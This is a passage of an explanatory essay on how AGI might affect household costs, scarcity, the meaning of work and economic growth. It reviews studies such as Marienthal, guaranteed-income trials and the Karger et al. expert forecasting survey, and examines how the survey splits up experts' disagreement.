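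AGI could change students' reasons for studying before schools looked any different. Many teenagers work for exams because good results lead to good jobs, and that motive would weaken if the jobs disappeared. Cowen describes a 15-year-old with terrible grades and no plans for college who was building a company around AI agents. Cowen thinks the boy has a reasonably good chance of doing very well. But one ambitious teenager is poor evidence about the others, most of whom would need another reason to learn.

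### Household services and prices

A family that uses AI to compare insurance policies or challenge a bill can save money immediately. It would save much less on anything that involves materials and physical work. Suppose it wants a new bathroom (the numbers are invented):

| | Today | AI does the design and paperwork | Robots also cut labour costs by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, quotes and paperwork | $2,000 | $100 | $100 |
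| Labour | $9,000 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| Materials | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $16,100 | $9,350 |

Nearly free expertise would make the bathroom about 11% cheaper, and robots would nearly halve the price. McCluskey expects capable general-purpose robots by about 2030, but Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing such work for decades. It is therefore very uncertain when the larger saving would come.

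The same is true of most household spending. In 2023, the average American household spent about 33% of its budget on housing, 17% on transport and 13% on food, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI that works only on a computer could make each of these a little cheaper, but it couldn't build houses or grow food.

Software should become much cheaper. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, expects people to ask a computer to make a program for them instead of buying one, but he also expects AI companies to create artificial scarcity. In *Work Quake*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he pictures a school that requires one company's AI, a neighbourhood telecoms network that supports only another's, and a car that won't start without monthly payments to a third. Whether a family benefits from a cheap technology depends partly on how easily the family can change supplier.

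### What would stay scarce

Even an economy with unlimited software and plenty of robots would have shortages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists land, energy, minerals, human attention, care and positional goods among the things that may remain scarce after AGI.

Land in a particular place is the simplest case. Suppose a bay has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one. If every family's income triples, each can bid three times as much, and the same 100 families get the houses. More wealth could make other places more attractive, for instance through faster transport, but it can't fit all 1,000 families on that bay.

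**Status** is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on how its holder compares with other people. It stays scarce however rich everyone becomes, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. But people can compete at more things. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still care who wins at the world championship and at the local club.

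**Human attention** takes time to give. An hour of someone's undivided attention takes an hour of their time, and AI can't change this, but it could free people from other work so that they have more hours to give. A parent who no longer had a job might spend the whole afternoon with a child or an elderly neighbour. Attention from family and friends might therefore become easier to get, while a famous surgeon or singer would still have only so many hours.

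**Services people want from a person** overlap with the market for live performance that Thompson and colleagues described. Cowen points out that an AI can't copy the life behind a Taylor Swift song. He has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out because he expects to compete on presence instead of knowledge. But it's unclear how many customers would pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. Someone who prefers a human adviser at the same price may well choose the AI if the human costs 50 times as much.

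### Whether people need work

In *The Abundance Paradox*, Kalash fears that abundance could alienate people if they no longer need to work, because employment has long given them meaning, structure and a sense of belonging. Kalash cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, whose worry in *The Human Condition* (1958) was slightly different. She feared that automation would free people from labour in a society that no longer knew of any higher activity that made this freedom worth having.

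Ruan notes that work provides a timetable, an identity, companionship, status and bargaining power as well as income. People who lose a job today usually lose all of these together, so we can't tell from their unhappiness which loss matters most.

The classic study of mass unemployment took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a textile factory, which closed in 1929–30. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans had fallen by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly, stopped often and struggled to say how they had spent the day.

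The researchers described most families in Marienthal as resigned. The families they called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, after allowing for children, while the apathetic ones had 19, so poverty could explain much of the despair. The study also had no comparison village, and the whole country was in a depression. Marienthal shows what can happen when a community loses its work and income together, which is a real possibility after AGI if governments don't replace lost wages.

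*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effects of work and money among 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh. The researchers randomly offered some people paid work for about two months, gave others a similar amount of money without work, and gave a comparison group neither. Work improved mental well-being substantially more than money did, and about two-thirds of those with jobs accepted an offer to continue for a short time without pay. This is the strongest evidence that work has value beyond the wage. But refugees in a camp have little else to do and few rights that would let them change that, so the result may apply more to enforced idleness than to leisure.

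**Guaranteed income.** OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A randomly assigned comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced work by only one to two hours a week, and that people used the extra time mostly for leisure. A companion study found that stress and mental health improved at first, but the gains had faded by the second year. Most people kept working, but they had good reason to, because the payments were too small to live on comfortably and everyone knew when they would end.

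**Lottery winners.** Larger sums also leave most people in work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish lottery players who won different amounts by chance. Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, or about $1,100 a year for a $100,000 prize. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large winners were still more satisfied with their lives 5 to 22 years later, though the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Unlike people replaced by AGI, these winners could keep jobs in which they were still needed.

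**Retirement** is the closest existing example of a secure and respectable life without paid work. Its effects on health are hard to measure because people often retire when they fall ill. *Does retirement improve health and life satisfaction?* (Gorry, Gorry and Slavov, 2018) avoided this problem by using the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions. It found that retirement made people more satisfied with their lives within four years and healthier later on. However, *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (Fitzpatrick and Moore, 2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working. Retirement may suit most people and still raise the risk of death for some. These findings may not apply to a 20-year-old after AGI, who might never have the career that retirees have behind them.

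Together, these studies suggest that life without paid work doesn't have to be empty. People cope much better when they have money and a respected place among others, and worst when they are poor and shut out of what everyone else does. None of the studies covers a whole society whose work has become unnecessary. People in such a society might miss being needed more than lottery winners do, or they might mind less because nobody else had a job either.

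### Amodei, Cowen and the worried experts

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei was fairly unworried about people losing meaning in their lives. He wrote that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and that it doesn't seem to bother them much. He thought meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still take on hard projects even if an AI could do them better. He has since become more worried about the transition. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still thought people could find purpose, but said society would first have to stop tying self-worth to economic value, and might handle the change badly.

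Cowen expects that rebuilding institutions will leave people "drenched in meaning" for a long time, to the point of exhaustion. He works harder because of AI, since learning to use it now brings a larger reward later. He says even a horse trainer who masters AI gets ahead of other trainers. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. Instead they kept working long weeks and took much of their extra leisure as a longer retirement. Cowen expects AI to strengthen that pattern, with years of intense work followed by years of leisure. At 64, he doubts he will reach the years of leisure unless AI greatly extends his life.

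Cowen may be right about the transition, at least for people like him. But his argument assumes that human skills will keep being rewarded. If AI could do everything the horse trainer does, learning to use it would no longer put the trainer ahead. Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment and predicts plenty of new jobs, such as gathering data for AI and helping other countries adopt it. But AGI might be able to do those jobs too.

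The most pessimistic of these accounts is *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), which reports on a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Respondents worried most about losing control over their own choices. Many also feared that people who lost their work identity would face a crisis of irrelevance, or that AI companions would make people less patient and less able to understand one another.

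These respondents are not a representative sample of experts. The center chose the more than 4,000 people it invited, and 386 of them answered at least one question. People who were already worried may have been more likely to reply, and the essay question, which was about how people could become resilient, encouraged them to describe dangers. It was also about AI with a much larger role in daily life, and did not mention AGI. The multiple-choice answers were less gloomy than the essays. When asked how people would feel about much more advanced AI systems, 33% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 31% expected the reverse, and 33% expected equal amounts.

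Downes, who also answered the survey, thinks people will adapt easily. He expects most office and manual jobs to disappear and three kinds of work to remain: caring for people, servicing machines, and having new experiences that others want to follow. In his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he suggests anxiety about purpose comes largely from professionals who are about to lose their status. That may explain why some experts worry, but the people who lost their sense of time in Marienthal were factory workers.

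## Why experts disagree about the size of the effects

People who expect very different economies in 2050 may disagree about how capable AI will be by then, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. To separate these two disagreements, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people for forecasts under three fixed levels of AI progress. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

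The final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Karger and colleagues usually group the AI company staff and policy researchers together as 52 "AI experts". "All experts" means these 52 plus the economists.

Of the 4,866 experts invited to take part in the survey, 121 (2.5%) did. Only two came from its list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists' answers were weighted to correct for experience and region, but weighting cannot show what the experts who didn't take part would have said.

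### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than that person's salary.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews research like a good PhD student, but AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". They can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help.
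- **Moderate:** AI is a collaborator. It can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, and write novels that a publisher would accept with ordinary editing. Taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could drive, and robots load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.
- **Rapid:** AI can surpass the best human workers. It does years of research in months or days, and no freelance programmer can outperform it. AI agents can manage a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do the dishes in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing if it fails meanwhile.

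Respondents estimated how likely a panel of experts in 2030 would be to choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The group averages are close:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Individuals differed much more than groups did. A quarter of the economists put the chance of slow progress at about 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

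### What they expect for growth, work and wealth

The table gives median forecasts for the United States. "Overall" forecasts take account of all the scenarios and how likely each one is. Growth is the annual average over the five years before each date.

| | Latest value | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | If rapid, 2030 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth: economists | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
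| GDP growth: all experts | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work: economists | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work: all experts | 62.6% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth: economists | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth: all experts | 71.2% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

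The "around 4%" growth in the paper's abstract is the 2050 figure for all experts combined. The AI experts' median is 5.3%, and the economists' is 3.5%.

In the economists' rapid scenario, AI outperforms the best human workers, but more than half of adults are still in the labour force 20 years later. Economists expect many of them to work in care and service jobs, which would grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force. In their written explanations, they most often attributed modest growth to slow adoption. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

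None of these figures would be unprecedented. American growth averaged 4.1% from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey's organisers. But the medians don't show how uncertain the economists are. If progress is rapid, their typical 80% range for growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%.

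### Splitting up the disagreement

In an invented example, Ana and Ben both give rapid progress a 20% chance but disagree about its effect on growth, while Cara and Dev agree about the effect but disagree about the chance.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 20% | 7% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Cara | 10% | 5% | 2% | 2.3% |
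| Dev | 30% | 5% | 2% | 2.9% |

Someone who saw only the overall forecasts couldn't tell which pair was arguing about AI and which about economics. Karger and colleagues could, because they had asked for each part separately. They proceeded as follows:

1. They turned each economist's low, middle and high forecasts into a full range of probabilities, one for rapid progress and one for slow and moderate progress combined.
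2. They pooled these ranges across all the economists.
3. They calculated the variance of the pooled forecasts, which is the average squared distance from their mean.
4. They divided the variance into four parts, according to where it came from.

| Source of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
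| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen, rather than from disagreement among them. Where they do disagree about growth in 2030, their disagreement about outcomes is roughly 50 times as large as their disagreement about the chance of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over whether it will come soon. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

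The ratio of 50 to 1 is misleading, though, because the method measures the two disagreements differently. Ana's and Ben's forecasts under rapid progress are each two points from their average of 5%, a variance of 4. The method multiplies this by the 20% chance of rapid progress and gets 0.8. For Cara and Dev it gets only 0.09. The first disagreement therefore looks nine times as large as the second, but Ana's and Ben's overall forecasts differ by 0.8 points and Cara's and Dev's by 0.6, which is nearly the same.

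The published figures allow a rough correction. Economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is, how fast the economy would grow with it, and how fast it would grow without it. The second disagreement affects overall growth forecasts for 2030 two or three times as much as the first, and the third affects them about 30 times as much as the first. Some of the third disagreement is about the effects of moderately capable AI, but some must be about things like ageing and trade.

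The survey supports the claim that timing explains little of the disagreement and, less strongly, the claim that the rest of the disagreement is about highly capable AI.

Economists' forecasts varied far more with their views about the effect of rapid AI progress than with how likely they thought it was. Those who gave it an above-median chance expected overall growth of 2.6% by 2030, against 2.2% for the others. The 16 economists who expected rapid progress to bring growth of at least 5% by 2030 also expected only 46.6% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if it happened, while the rest expected 58%.

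The result also depends on who took part. If Cara and Dev both thought that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, their overall forecasts would be 4.8% and 10.4%, and their disagreement about timing would matter a great deal. Few of the survey's economists expect growth anywhere near 30%. Cunningham may therefore be right about people who take explosive growth seriously, even if he is wrong about this sample.

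### Whether the rapid scenario is AGI

The scenario counts as AGI by most recent definitions. Its AI, which no freelance programmer can beat and which runs companies well, exceeds DeepMind's "Competent" level, and the scenario also requires robots, which most definitions leave out. It falls short of Restrepo's definition, in which AI can do every kind of work. In the scenario, AI could also cost as much as a human worker, and the amount of compute is unspecified, so firms might have little reason to switch to AI.

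Respondents may have imagined something weaker than the text described. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the text mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. Those respondents were therefore forecasting the effects of AGI with poor robots, for which the weak-link model also predicts modest growth.

We can learn little about AGI from the 2030 forecasts, because the growth figure covers the five years up to the start of 2030, while the scenario describes AI at the end of that year. The 2050 forecasts are more useful for this debate.

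### Anchoring on the past

Karger and colleagues displayed charts of past data prominently beside the questions, and they acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to that data. The public's answers make this more plausible. Their median forecast for growth by 2030 was 2.4%, the latest value on the chart, and hundreds of people without training in economics are unlikely to have reached that number independently.

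The scenario question also included an anchor, an earlier panel's estimates of about 30%, 48% and 22% for slow, moderate and rapid progress. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%, close to the panel's figure, but their averages for slow and rapid progress differed from the panel's.

Staying close to past growth can be a considered judgement. American growth per person has held near 2% through many inventions, and several economists made that argument. Showing the charts to only a random half of the respondents would let researchers measure how much of the 3.5% came from the argument rather than the charts.

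### Progress since the survey

Part of the slow scenario is already out of date. In that scenario AI rarely solves difficult problems in 2030, but the Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. Robots are a large part of the moderate and rapid scenarios, though, and AI has progressed much more slowly in housework than in mathematics and programming. It is therefore hard to say which scenario best fits the world of late 2026.

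Opinions had begun to shift before the survey closed. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 25%, compared with 10% and 40% in the main survey. The panel was made up of different people, which may explain some of the change. But its economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 was still 2.5%, and their forecast assuming rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly lower than in the main survey.

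The scenario probabilities are therefore out of date, but the forecasts that assume rapid progress are not. If someone has already assumed a more capable model and still expects 3.5% growth, evidence about the model's effects could contradict that forecast, but news of its release doesn't.

The economists expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of American working hours by the beginning of 2030. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that the share had already reached 5.7% in August 2025, up 1.6 percentage points in nine months. At that pace, it would pass 10.1% in autumn 2027. If it does, the economists will have underestimated how fast AI spreads as well as what it can do.

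### The record of AI forecasts

Todd (October 2026) scored the previous 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

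Todd's own March 2025 projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had already reached $100 billion in July.

Forecasters have done better over other periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists, conducted about six years before ChatGPT, and judged their forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall. Yet the newsletter Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. These findings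 are compatible because forecasts can be accurate on average across many milestones and still be far off for one kind of system.

People are also too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

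Errors about jobs have sometimes gone the other way. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Geoffrey Hinton has admitted his job predictions were wrong. He had expected AI to replace radiologists. AI did become useful in radiology, as he foresaw, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists.

A record of underestimating capability is a good reason to raise the chance of rapid progress. But even if the economists became certain of rapid progress, by their own figures their growth forecast for 2050 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. For growth to reach 30%, they would also have to be wrong about adoption, robots and bottlenecks, and benchmark scores don't test those beliefs.

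Revenue is more closely tied to the economy. It shows that customers find AI worth paying for sooner than forecasters expected, which is modest evidence for faster adoption. But $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so forecasters could be wrong about revenue by a factor of two and still be right about economic growth.

### Fact, definition and value

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as where people would work if AI could do most office jobs. Economists expect 57% of the labour force to be in care and service jobs by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, while AI experts expect about 50%. If that progress happens, employment statistics will show which group's forecast was closer.

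Other disputes are about definitions. If AI progresses rapidly, growth at the rates economists forecast would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies, and around 10 million fewer people would be in the labour force because of AI. Karger and colleagues call such shifts substantial but not "transformative", which they reserve for something like 30% growth. Someone else could accept the same numbers and call the result transformative. People can also disagree about what counts as "normal", since Narayanan and Kapoor apply the word even to electricity. Data can't settle these disputes, but they mostly disappear once each side gives a number.

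People who share a forecast can still disagree because their values differ. The economists expected a more generous unemployment insurance scheme to change neither growth nor participation, but 62% supported it anyway. They expected a government job guarantee to raise participation by one percentage point, yet only 14% supported it, compared with 57% of the public. This gap may be partly about facts, because many economists thought the guaranteed jobs would be unproductive. But someone could agree with them about that and still want the guarantee, because they think a person is better off in an unproductive job than in none.
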